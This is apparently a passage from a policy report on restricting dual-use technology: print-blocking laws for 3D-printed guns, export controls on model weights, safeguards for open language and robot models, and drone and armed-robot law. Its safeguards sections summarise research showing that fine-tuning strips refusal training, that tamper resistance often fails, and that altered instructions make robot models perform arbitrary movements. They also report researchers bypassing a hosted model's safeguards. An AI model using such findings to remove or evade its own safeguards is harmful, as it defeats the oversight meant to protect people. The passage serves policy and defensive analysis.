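Even software that rarely errs could produce mostly false alarms, because so few print jobs are gun parts. This would happen, for example, if one job in 100,000 were a gun part and the software caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs. These numbers are only illustrative.

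Out of 10 million print jobs, 100 would be gun parts. The software would flag those 100 and about 100,000 harmless jobs, so only about one in a thousand flagged jobs would be gun parts. The next table shows how this proportion changes if the software makes fewer mistakes.

| Harmless jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms in 10 million jobs | Share of flagged jobs that are gun parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
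| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 50% |

For even half of the alarms to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than one harmless job in 100,000. A strict threshold might achieve that, since most people print things that look nothing like a gun, but it would also miss more gun parts.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a printer refuses a job. Neither law requires the printer to report the refusal to anyone. At a 1% error rate, a hobbyist who prints 200 objects a year would face about two mistaken refusals, which is annoying but bearable. But if police received every alarm, they would have to investigate about a thousand innocent people for each person printing a gun part.

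False alarms would also affect some users more than others. If a small business sells a hook that happens to resemble a forbidden design, its printers might refuse to make it every day. Neither law gives the owner a way to appeal, though regulators could add one.

Regulators still have to decide how many errors to accept. California's June bill would have required them to set maximum rates for false alarms and missed gun parts, and barred them from requiring the software to catch every part. The enacted law omits both provisions. New York's law requires a working group to recommend minimum performance standards but doesn't specify them.

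### Objections and replies

Critics expect the laws to block harmless designs as well. Rory Mir of the digital rights group EFF told Lieb that a pipe might look like a gun part, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a device that makes a gun fire automatically. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) raises the same concern about ordinary machine parts.

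Mir also objects that a printer might send each design to a remote server for checking. This could expose artists' unpublished work and companies' unreleased products. A printer that checked designs itself would avoid this problem, but it would need enough computing power and regular updates to its library. Neither law requires the check to happen on the printer.

Printers that run open-source firmware are harder to fit into such a system because their owners can change or replace the software, and so could remove the check. The June bill described two main ways to build the block in. A manufacturer could put the detection software in the printer's firmware, or make the printer accept jobs only from one approved program. Either would work best on a locked machine. The bill also directed regulators to consider methods compatible with open-source designs, if they were at least as hard to defeat.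 The final law omits that instruction, so regulators could still allow open firmware but don't have to look for a way to do so.

A large company could spread the cost of certification over thousands of printers, but volunteers who maintain free firmware may have nobody to do the paperwork. EFF argued in April that print blocking would harm competition. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026) lists the Free Software Foundation, the repair company iFixit and several community workshops among the bill's opponents. The bill's supporters included the state's police chiefs' association and a teachers' union.

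Someone determined to print a gun can also get around blocking software. Lieb reports an estimate of over 3 million 3D printers worldwide, and those already in use don't have the software. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing pointed out that people can also alter a design or print it somewhere else. His association supports both states' efforts, but he told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called the legislation mostly a political statement.

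Supporters reply that a block can be useful without being perfect, because it only has to raise the effort enough that some people give up. The June bill took this view and asked only for an "acceptably low level of evasion". Everytown for Gun Safety's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes two teenagers of the kind a block might stop. Police found two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, and investigated a 16-year-old in San Diego accused of supplying guns.

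Some evidence suggests that extra effort deters people. The teenager in Singapore who gave up on printing a gun cited cost and technical problems. Many people also use the same few designs, above all the FGC-9, so even a small library of forbidden designs could inconvenience many beginners. But the deterrent may not last. Once one skilled person publishes a version that printers accept, everyone else can download it, and regulators have to add it to the library.

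A block would therefore probably reduce impulsive and unskilled attempts for a while, but do little to stop organised sellers. Whether that benefit justifies checking every print job depends on the error rate, which nobody yet knows. Given that uncertainty, it was sensible to make the mandates conditional on feasibility, although a standard could show that blocking is possible without showing that it reduces crime.

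Another objection, on principle, is that the bill "regulates a tool, not the crime", as industry critic David Tobin says in *Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry* (Listek, 2026). States do regulate some tools when the possible harm is serious and the burden is small, but this bill would burden every printer buyer, and almost none of them want to make a gun.

### Suits against suppliers of printers and filament

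Local governments in California have also taken action against companies that they allege promote their products to people making illegal guns, an approach that doesn't involve installing software on printers.

In 2024 San Diego County sued Defense Distributed and two related companies over the Coast Runner, a desktop milling machine. California had in effect outlawed Defense Distributed's earlier machine, the Ghost Gunner, in 2022. County supervisor Terra Lawson-Remer said the Coast Runner was the same machine under another name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ghost Gunner company accused of rebranding ploy to dodge California ban* (2024). Giffords (2024), whose lawyers represent the county, said the companies were illegally marketing and selling the Coast Runner to people without a licence to make guns.

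State law makes such claims easier to bring. It forbids selling a printer or milling machine whose sole or primary function is to make guns. It also presumes that a company is breaking the law if it aims its advertising at people who want to make guns and then sells them a machine without checking who they are. The company can contest that presumption in court.

On 5 October 2026, San Diego County sued Polymaker for unfair competition and false advertising. Polymaker makes filament, the plastic that 3D printers melt and shape. According to *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, 2026), the county alleges that the company developed gun-themed products, sponsored people who promote gun printing and gave technical advice on using its plastic for guns. The county accepts in its complaint that filament has many lawful uses and doesn't ask for a ban on it.

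Sharp (2026) reported in *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* that the county also points to Polymaker filament seized from the home workshop of a 16-year-old whom the suit describes as a would-be school shooter. Polymaker did not respond to Sharp's requests for comment. The seizure is weak evidence that the advertising mattered, since someone who wants to print a gun can use filament from many other companies.

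Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights site, objects that the county is suing over what the company says and whom it talks to, which raises free-speech questions. He also criticizes California's definition of a gun "precursor part", which includes items that a company markets as something to turn into a frame or receiver. The state has applied this definition to a solid block of aluminium. If a court accepted the county's reasoning, a company's advertising could change the legal status of an ordinary material.

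Even if the county wins, the effect may be modest, because filament companies could comply by ending their promotions to gun makers and still sell the same plastic. But unlike a printer mandate, such a suit puts no burden on ordinary customers. A similar law on robots could target a company that advertised motors or flight controllers for attacking people, without affecting suppliers that sell the same parts to schools.

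### Brackets, gears and housings

A blueprint detection algorithm would be much less useful for robots than for guns. A gun receiver has to hold particular parts in particular places, so its shape is a fairly good clue to its purpose. The shape of a robot bracket depends mostly on the motor it holds. Software might recognise which motor the bracket fits, but that motor could be for a humanoid, a camera mount or another 3D printer.

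Suppose a state put all 75 printed parts of the LeRobot Humanoid in a library of forbidden designs, and printer software recognised every one correctly. The software would refuse everyone who tried to build the robot. If one builder in 10,000 was planning an attack, the other 9,999 refusals would stop lawful work. Better matching could not improve this ratio, because attackers and lawful builders print the same files. With guns, more accurate software might reduce false alarms.

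A printer also handles only one job at a time. To tell the parts of a robot from unrelated brackets, the system would have to keep a record of what each person had printed and perhaps combine records from several printers. That would be far more intrusive than checking single files for gun parts, and it would still not reveal what the robot was for.

Blocking 3D printers from making a robot's parts would not reliably stop people from building it. They could cut many of the structural parts from wood or metal instead, and people who want a drone can buy a finished frame.

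A library limited to weapon parts would make more sense. It might include a holder shaped to fit a particular explosive, and the extra burden would be small if printers already checked for guns. New York's and California's laws cover only guns and gun parts, so legislators would have to extend them. But a general release mechanism would be a poor candidate for the library, because drones also drop seeds, fishing bait and rescue supplies. Someone who had obtained explosives could also make a simple holder without a printer.

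The gun mandates may affect people who build robots. Software might misclassify parts such as tubes, housings and hand grips as pieces of a gun. New York's law also covers computer-driven milling machines, which many robotics laboratories use, and it exempts only buyers who hold both gun licences. California's June bill exempted printers made exclusively for engineering and aerospace companies, but the final law does not. California's Department of Justice can still add exemptions for universities and companies, whereas New York's agencies have no express power to add any.

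## Can an open control model be restricted, or made safer before release?

US export law does not stop anyone from publishing the weights of a robot control model. One rule did cover the weights of some large AI models, but it exempted open ones, and the Commerce Department never enforced it. The EU's AI Act covers some open models, though probably few that control robots. People who have a model's weights can undo much of its safety training, so that training is not a dependable substitute for law. A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control, since it can refuse requests and cut off users.

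The firearm record is little help here. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and it carries over to robots only in part.

### The export rule that exempted open weights

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Developers would have needed authorisation to send such weights to many countries. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology.

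The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It exempted open models of any size, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training exceeded 10^26 operations. Each strong open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. Gun files, however, stay controlled no matter how widely they circulate.

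AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, includes security guidelines for data centres. The guidelines state that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

The exemption fits poorly with the rule's aim of keeping advanced AI from malicious actors, who can download an open model as easily as anyone else. But requiring a licence for weights already online would have achieved little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them.

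In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed that announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress, and noted that the Diffusion Rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce formally repealed it.

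The Commerce Department issued the repeal on 19 November 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal also removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A government that wanted to control robot model weights would have to write a new export classification.

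### The June 2026 order against two hosted models

Commerce took a more direct approach on 12 June 2026, when it sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

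Commerce allowed some organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order's controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce said it could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

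The legal basis for treating access to a model on a company's own servers as an export is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this interpretation novel. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that access to online software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

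The order did not apply to open weights, and Commerce could not easily use the same kind of letter to restrict them. The letter relied partly on a power over items subject to the export regulations, which generally do not cover published information. To restrict weights that are already online, Commerce would probably have to write an exception to that rule, like the one for gun files.

Weights not yet published are a harder case because they can still be subject to the regulations. Commerce might try to stop their release by letter, but nobody has tested whether it can. A court would also have to consider whether weights are protected speech, which *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls unclear.

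An American order also leaves foreign developers free to publish. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any business can download and run on its own hardware. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the release as the market's reply. Z.ai could hardly have prepared the model in a day, so the timing was probably a coincidence. Still, customers who had just lost access to Fable had an alternative that the US government couldn't shut down.

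Some US officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models, alleging that these copy the abilities of American ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Such a duty would make more sense for robots than the Diffusion Rule's approach, since a robot model's risk depends little on whether its weights are published. It would be difficult to decide which models are risky enough for the duty to apply.

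### Why a compute threshold misses robot models

Regulators often use training compute, the total number of calculations needed to train a model, as a rough measure of its capability. This works fairly well for language models, because bigger models trained on more data can usually do more. But even the largest open robot models were trained with far less compute than the Diffusion Rule's threshold.

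Nvidia reported that training the first version of GR00T took roughly 50,000 hours of H100 chip time. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usually used for training, so the total was at most about 50,000 × 3,600 × 10^15, or 1.8 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a five-hundredth of the threshold, and the actual total was lower because chips run well below their maximum speed during training.

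The table gives similar estimates for two other models. OpenVLA is an open vision-language-action model from 2024. Its developers trained it for 14 days on 64 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An outside developer released the walking policy for the Asimov humanoid. The policy's training time is a guess based on ten billion simulated steps, each used five times.

| Model | Trained numbers | Operations in robot training | Times below 10^26 |
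|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | 2 billion | at most 1.8 × 10^23 | over 500 |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | at most 2.4 × 10^22 | over 4,000 |
| Asimov walking policy | 3.25 million | about 10^18 | about 100 million |

GR00T and OpenVLA also started from existing models trained on text and images. Counting that earlier training would raise their totals, but the totals would still be less than a hundredth of the threshold.

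Two practical limits keep robot models small. A robot has to react quickly, often using a computer it can carry, so developers avoid very large networks. Robot data is also scarce, because a person usually has to record each demonstration. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number adjusted during training) for each token (a small unit of data). A model with 3 billion parameters, such as π0.5, would need more than 5,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The largest training sets that open language-model developers have described contain tens of trillions of tokens.

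A government could lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would cover many other models. A threshold of 10^23 operations would include many ordinary language models and might still miss OpenVLA. A threshold of 10^18 would include student projects, since one gaming graphics card can perform that many operations in a day.

Training compute is also a poor guide to documented harm. The Ukrainian targeting software described earlier uses small networks, and a hand-written autopilot such as ArduPilot requires no training compute. A compute threshold would miss both and apply first to large general models.

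Restricting chips has a similar weakness. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The chips used to train the largest language models are an obvious candidate. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

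The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals roughly 760 H100 chips. A Chinese robotics company that rented just under that number could repeat GR00T N1's training in less than three days. The rule may slow the development of the largest models, but it allows ample computing power to train a robot model.

Regulators could instead restrict models based on what they can do. For instance, testers could check whether a model lets a novice fly a drone into a moving target. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify technical parameters that make AI models a concern and add them to a temporary category on its control list. Regulating capabilities would suit robots better than a compute threshold, but someone would have to design the tests and repeat them after fine-tuning.

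### The EU's treatment of open models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. These criteria are only indicative, and the Commission cites a game-playing model as an example of one too narrow to qualify.

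A walking policy clearly falls outside this definition. A vision-language-action model could come close to 10^23 operations if regulators count the language model inside it, but it would probably fall outside too because its main output is movement. A model that controls a robot and also holds a conversation would be harder to classify.

If a robot model did count as general-purpose, publishing it under an open licence would exempt its developer from most of the documentation duties. The developer would still have to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, but neither requirement does much to prevent an attack.

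The Act is stricter with models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, even if the models are open. The EU therefore covers the most powerful open models, which the Diffusion Rule left out. The Commission can also designate a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. It might use this power on a widely used robot model, but only if the model counts as general-purpose.

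The EU AI Act has separate rules for complete AI systems, such as a robot with its software. It exempts systems released under open licences unless somebody puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or for certain uses that the Act bans or requires people to disclose. It also excludes military systems and puts no duties on people who use AI only for private, non-professional purposes. A company selling an AI-controlled machine in Europe may therefore have to show that it is safe, while a person who builds one at home from the same files usually won't.

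### How well safeguards work in open language models

Developers have three main ways to make an open model safer before they publish it. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, remove dangerous material from its training data, or train it to resist later tampering. Researchers have tested all three on language models.

Refusal training is the most common safeguard. It works reasonably well against ordinary users who ask for something dangerous, but poorly against people willing to train the model further. Özcan and colleagues list this weakness among the risks for which current rules are inadequate. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning a language model on harmless data could unintentionally weaken its refusals.

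Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, which is a particular problem for robots because nearly every user has to fine-tune the model. If a robot model had learned to refuse certain instructions, a school that fine-tuned it to sort blocks might weaken the refusals without noticing.

Filtering the training data is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question.

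Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harm while leaving it easy to retrain for other purposes. Early results looked promising, but Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that the protection often failed after small changes to the test, such as a different random starting point. Tamper resistance may still be possible, but developers should not rely on a method that only its inventors have tested.

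Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI took the more cautious approach of assuming that somebody would remove the safeguards. Its researchers trained the models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result. They concluded that the models stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open models could do. This directly tests marginal risk, and a robotics laboratory could do the same by fine-tuning its model for a harmful task under controlled conditions.

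### What researchers have tested on robot models

No one appears to have published a test of data filtering or tamper-resistant training on a vision-language-action model. Research on making these models safer has mostly dealt with accidents, bad instructions and attacks on the text a robot receives.

The strongest results are in preventing accidents. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trained a model to avoid unsafe behaviour, such as hitting things, while it carried out household tasks in a simulator. Its total penalty for safety violations was about 84% lower than that of the best earlier method, and it completed slightly more tasks. Preventing accidents matters for ordinary owners, but a robot trained this way may still do whatever a malicious owner asks.

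Hsieh and colleagues (2025) came closer to refusal in *Do What?*, where they taught a model to recognise instructions it could not carry out, for example because they mentioned an object that wasn't there. A robot model can therefore learn to decline an instruction, but declining a harmful one is harder because the object may be present and the movement possible.

Jones, Robey and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025) that altered instructions could make widely used models produce almost any movement they were capable of. The text did not have to refer to anything harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous words would miss many such instructions.

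A separate program can also check the robot's plans before it moves. RoboGuard, published by Ravichandran and colleagues in 2025, checks a language model's plans for a robot against safety rules suited to the robot's surroundings. When the researchers attacked the system, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to less than 2.5%. Such a guard is useful when a hospital or warehouse controls the robot and somebody else tries to misuse it, but it offers little protection against the robot's owner, who can leave it out.

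### Why a movement policy cannot judge a task

A walking policy has too little information to refuse a harmful task. The Berkeley humanoid's policy, for example, receives only the state of the robot's body and the speed the user wants, neither of which shows why the robot is walking.

Suppose two people each tell such a robot to walk forward at half a metre per second. One robot carries a first-aid kit to an injured person, and the other carries a bomb of the same weight. If the ground is the same, the policy receives practically the same numbers in both cases and produces the same movements. Any rule built into the policy that blocked the bomb delivery would also block the first-aid delivery.

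Better safety training would not help, because the input lacks the facts the policy would need. Filtering the training data would not help either, because the data consists of simulated steps, turns and recoveries from falls, all of which a harmless robot needs. A designer could limit the policy's top speed or joint forces, which might reduce injuries, but the limits would affect every user equally, and an owner could train a new policy without them.

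An autopilot has slightly more information, because it tracks where the drone is and where it is going. Its software can therefore block flights near an airport, but it can't determine whether a drone over a field is inspecting crops or looking for soldiers.

A vision-language-action model receives both camera images and the instruction, so it could refuse a plainly violent request. But many harmful tasks do not look violent. Pouring a liquid into a glass can be harmless or lethal depending on the liquid, and the effect of pressing a button depends on what it is connected to, but the camera images often don't show what the liquid is or what the button controls.

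Tamper resistance and data filtering are less useful for robot control models than for biology models. In biology, a developer can separate much of the dangerous knowledge from the rest and make it hard to relearn. A robot's harmful actions mostly consist of the same reaching, gripping and pushing as its useful ones, so a model that was hard to train on these movements would be useless. If a model can learn new tasks from 50 demonstrations, as in the SO-101 tests, it could learn many harmful tasks just as easily. Filtering might work for a few narrow skills, such as aiming a weapon.

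### Hosted models and what a provider can do

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. The user sends a request, and perhaps camera images, over the internet and receives an answer or a command for the robot. The provider keeps the weights, so it can enforce rules after release.

In the best-known case involving a weapon, in January 2025, OpenAI cut off access for a developer who called himself STS 3D. He had posted videos of a motorised rifle mount that he controlled by speaking to an OpenAI model. OpenAI told the news site Futurism that it had identified the project as a breach of its policies and had told him to stop. Its rules forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons or to automate certain systems that could affect people's safety.

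This shows that a provider can act against a known user without a court order or a new law. But it was an easy case, because the developer had published the evidence himself. The hosted model only turned speech into commands, while other software and motors moved the rifle. After the cut-off, the developer still had the mount and could in principle have connected it to an open speech or language model.

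Providers can also block individual requests. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask the main model to do. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon's researchers had found in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made fully resistant to such techniques. A mistaken refusal from a chatbot is mainly annoying, but a robot that stops halfway through a task may drop what it is carrying or fall over, so its developer also has to design a safe way for it to stop.

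| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking requests | provider can check each one | works only if the owner keeps the check |
| Stopping a known user | provider closes the account | developer has no way to do it |
| Fixing a new weakness | one update reaches everyone | each owner decides whether to install it |
| Losing the connection | the hosted part stops | robot carries on |
| Order from a government | can stop every user at once | can affect future releases |
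| Camera images | may go to the provider | can stay with the owner |

Many lawful users prefer open weights for the reasons in the last three rows. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks because of a problem they had not caused. A farm or a rescue team could not accept such an outage in its robots, and a hospital may be unable to send patient video to another company.

Hosting also works badly for fast control. A walking robot needs constant corrections, so even a short network delay could make it fall. In March 2025 Google described a design for its Gemini Robotics model in which a large part of the model runs in a data centre and a smaller part on the robot turns its output into movements. A few months later Google offered selected testers a version that runs entirely on the robot. The company can choose who receives that version, but it can no longer check every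 request.

A provider that keeps its weights private also has to prevent theft, which is harder with small models. Under the Diffusion Rule's guidelines, data centres had to limit how fast information could leave any system with access to controlled weights. According to AGORA's copy, the guidelines required extra protection if somebody could extract the weights within six months. Such limits help protect the largest models because their weights take up so much space. A robot model with 3 billion weights, however, takes up about 6 gigabytes, which an ordinary broadband connection can transfer in minutes.

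Providers can refuse or cut off users most effectively when a model handles speech, planning and general reasoning, because those requests show something about the user's purpose. Open language models can already do much of that work, though often less well. Providers can learn less about a user's purpose from movement software, which usually has to run on the robot, and capable versions are already free to download.

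## Can the law act on what people do with a robot instead of on its design?

US law already does this for drones. Anyone may publish or download plans for one, but flying it with a dangerous weapon attached is illegal, and most drones need a registration number and a radio signal that identifies them. No such federal rules exist for ground robots. By August 2026, bills to ban armed ground robots had failed in California and stalled in Massachusetts. In the EU, product rules fall mainly on companies that sell robots, so if a person builds one at home and injures somebody with it, their liability will mostly depend on ordinary national law on accidents.

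Few of these rules restrict publishing, so they largely avoid the kind of free-speech disputes that arose over gun files. Their main weakness is that somebody has to find the person responsible, often after the harm is done.

### Arming a drone and flying it

Section 363 of a 2018 aviation law, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, forbids operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The definition of a weapon comes from another statute and covers almost anything that is used to cause death or serious injury, or that could readily do so. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) gives guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples. The ban applies whether the drone was bought in a shop or built from open files.

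The ban applies only when the drone flies, so a person who arms one and keeps it in a garage has not broken the law's ban. The penalty is low, a civil fine of up to $25,000 per violation. Hardee and Torphy (2025), officials at the Justice Department and the FBI, told the Senate that this would be the maximum under section 363 even for a fatal attack. Prosecutors could bring other charges for a killing, but the officials complained that strong penalties are available only if the conduct fits an offence written for something else.

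The law can often act on what people do with a robot. In 2020 a Pennsylvania man was sentenced to five years in prison for unlawfully possessing guns and explosives and for dropping explosive devices from an unregistered drone to terrorise a former girlfriend. In 2024 a jury convicted Edward Kelley of conspiring to murder federal employees. He had planned to attack the FBI's office in Knoxville, Tennessee, with car bombs and drones carrying incendiary devices. He is serving a life sentence.

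The Justice Department's draft *Crime-Free and Secure Skies Act of 2022* would have made it a crime to equip a drone with a weapon, even if no one flew it. The SAFER SKIES Act, enacted in December 2025, raises the maximum prison term for people who knowingly use a drone in certain federal crimes. According to the text on CounselStack, the maximum doubles or rises by five years, whichever is less. A four-year maximum becomes eight years, and a 20-year maximum becomes 25.

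### Registration and Remote ID for home-built drones

The FAA began registering small drones in December 2015. A federal appeals court struck down the rules in May 2017, and Congress restored them that December. A hobbyist must now register before flying any drone, bought or home-built, that weighs more than 250 grams, and mark the registration number on the outside. The number identifies the owner and covers all of that person's drones.

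Since March 2024 the FAA has also enforced a rule called Remote ID. A drone must broadcast its identity and position by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, along with the position of its pilot or take-off point, so that police nearby can find the person flying it. Companies must build this into the drones they sell. People who build a drone for education or recreation don't have to build it in, but they must either attach a broadcast module, a small part that anyone can buy, or keep the drone in sight at an FAA-approved location. The rule relies on these builders' cooperation because nobody inspects a home-built drone before it flies.

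It is unclear how many owners comply. They had registered more than 791,000 drones by October 2024, but Hardee and Torphy point out that this figure excludes drones whose owners ignored the requirement. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that the state, local and tribal police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID. It also described finding a drone's operator as one of the biggest challenges for police, who may lack the equipment to read the Remote ID signal even when a drone sends one.

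The tools have since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and in March it showed local police an app that displays the registration details of nearby drones. But five months after the planned completion date, the Department of Homeland Security had not confirmed that its own app for police was finished. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part in the lookup system and has no direct access to the FAA's drone data.

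The pilot of a drone is often hard to find. In 73 operations at the Super Bowl and other large gatherings, the FBI detected 1,210 drones flying illegally and located the operator in 377 cases, just under a third. Many of those flights probably took place before Remote ID was in force, so the share may have risen. But the FBI's teams had specialist equipment, and they covered fewer than one in a thousand of the events that qualified for protection. Blanco (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the SAFER SKIES Act lets state and local agencies detect and stop unsafe drones themselves, which should extend that coverage.

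Penalties have been rare. Between October 2022 and June 2024 the FAA proposed fines for only 27 people, totalling $341,413, or about $12,600 each (FAA, 2024). Congress has since raised the general maximum for unsafe or unauthorised flights to $75,000 per violation. In January 2026 the agency stopped resolving most violations without legal action. Under an FAA policy of April 2026, some first-time violators can settle quickly for a reduced penalty if they admit the violation and give up their right to appeal. People who fly armed drones can't use this option.

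Registration also gives prosecutors a charge that is easy to prove. In 2022 the operator of a drone carrying contraband to a federal prison in Beaumont, Texas, pleaded guilty to felony registration violations and received eight months. Gun laws work similarly when police charge someone with possessing an unserialised gun.

### State bills on armed robots

Section 363 covers only aircraft, so a person can mount a gun on a four-legged robot without violating it. Sellers already offer robots with flamethrowers, and others have put machine guns on robot dogs, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). This summary by the law firm Mintz covers the bill that has come closest to closing the gap.

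The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would make it unlawful to "manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate" a robot with a weapon, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). It would also ban using a robot to threaten a crime, or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone. Violators could face criminal penalties, and people who suffered harm could sue. The bill would exempt federal defence work and the state's National Guard, and would let police use robots in defined cases such as bomb disposal. The attorney general could grant waivers for research and teaching.

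The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* uses suitably broad definitions. It defines a robotic device as one capable of "locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" that works at a distance from its operator, whether it follows commands or reacts to sensors. That includes drones and humanoids, and probably a remote-controlled tabletop arm. The bill defines a weapon as a device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury".

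This differs from the federal drone rule, which also counts objects that people use as weapons. A kitchen knife is designed for cutting food, so a robot arm holding one would probably be legal in Massachusetts until somebody used it to threaten or hurt a person. That makes sense for a cooking robot, but it would also let robots carry improvised weapons until then.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and the Senate sent it to its budget committee the next day. LegiScan's *MA H5444* showed no further action as of the end of August. Formal sessions normally end on 31 July. Legislators can now hold later ones for bills that a conference committee of both chambers is negotiating (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*), but H.5444 had not reached that stage because the Senate had not passed it. Its chances this session therefore look poor.

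California's AB 2681 failed despite almost no opposition. The bill would have fined people between $100 and $2,000 for building, modifying, selling, transferring or operating an armed robot, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681*. It exempted academic research, film props and supervised robot competitions without guns. Boston Dynamics, a robot maker that has pledged not to arm its own machines, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024) listed no known opposition and recorded an Assembly vote of 71 to 0.

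Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2681 in September 2024. He supported its aim but objected that it would also have stopped police from using remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force, for example against an armed suspect behind a barricade (California Office of the Governor, *AB 2681 Veto Message*, 2024). A second attempt, *Senate Bill No. 93* (California Legislature, 2025), failed in February 2026. The disagreement is over police robots, so a bill limited to private individuals would probably meet less resistance.

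### Who counts as a manufacturer in the EU?

Two EU laws matter most for a home-built robot, and both treat its builder as a manufacturer, with very different consequences.

The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for powered machines with moving parts. It applies generally from 20 January 2027 (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). It defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a machine and either sells it under their own name or puts it into service for their own use. A hobbyist who builds a humanoid at home appears to meet the second condition. Formally, this person has to assess the risks, prepare technical documents, sign a declaration that the robot meets EU requirements and attach a CE mark, just as a factory would.

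Few hobbyists will do this, and inspectors are unlikely to notice, because they mostly check goods on sale. The regulation exempts machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories, which helps universities but not people with a robot at home. Companies face a stricter check, by an outside body, if a self-learning system performs a safety function, such as stopping the machine when a person comes near. Part of the AI Act may apply to the same robot, and Perlo and colleagues call the overlapping requirements "confusing and tangled".

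The new Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a defective product injures somebody. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

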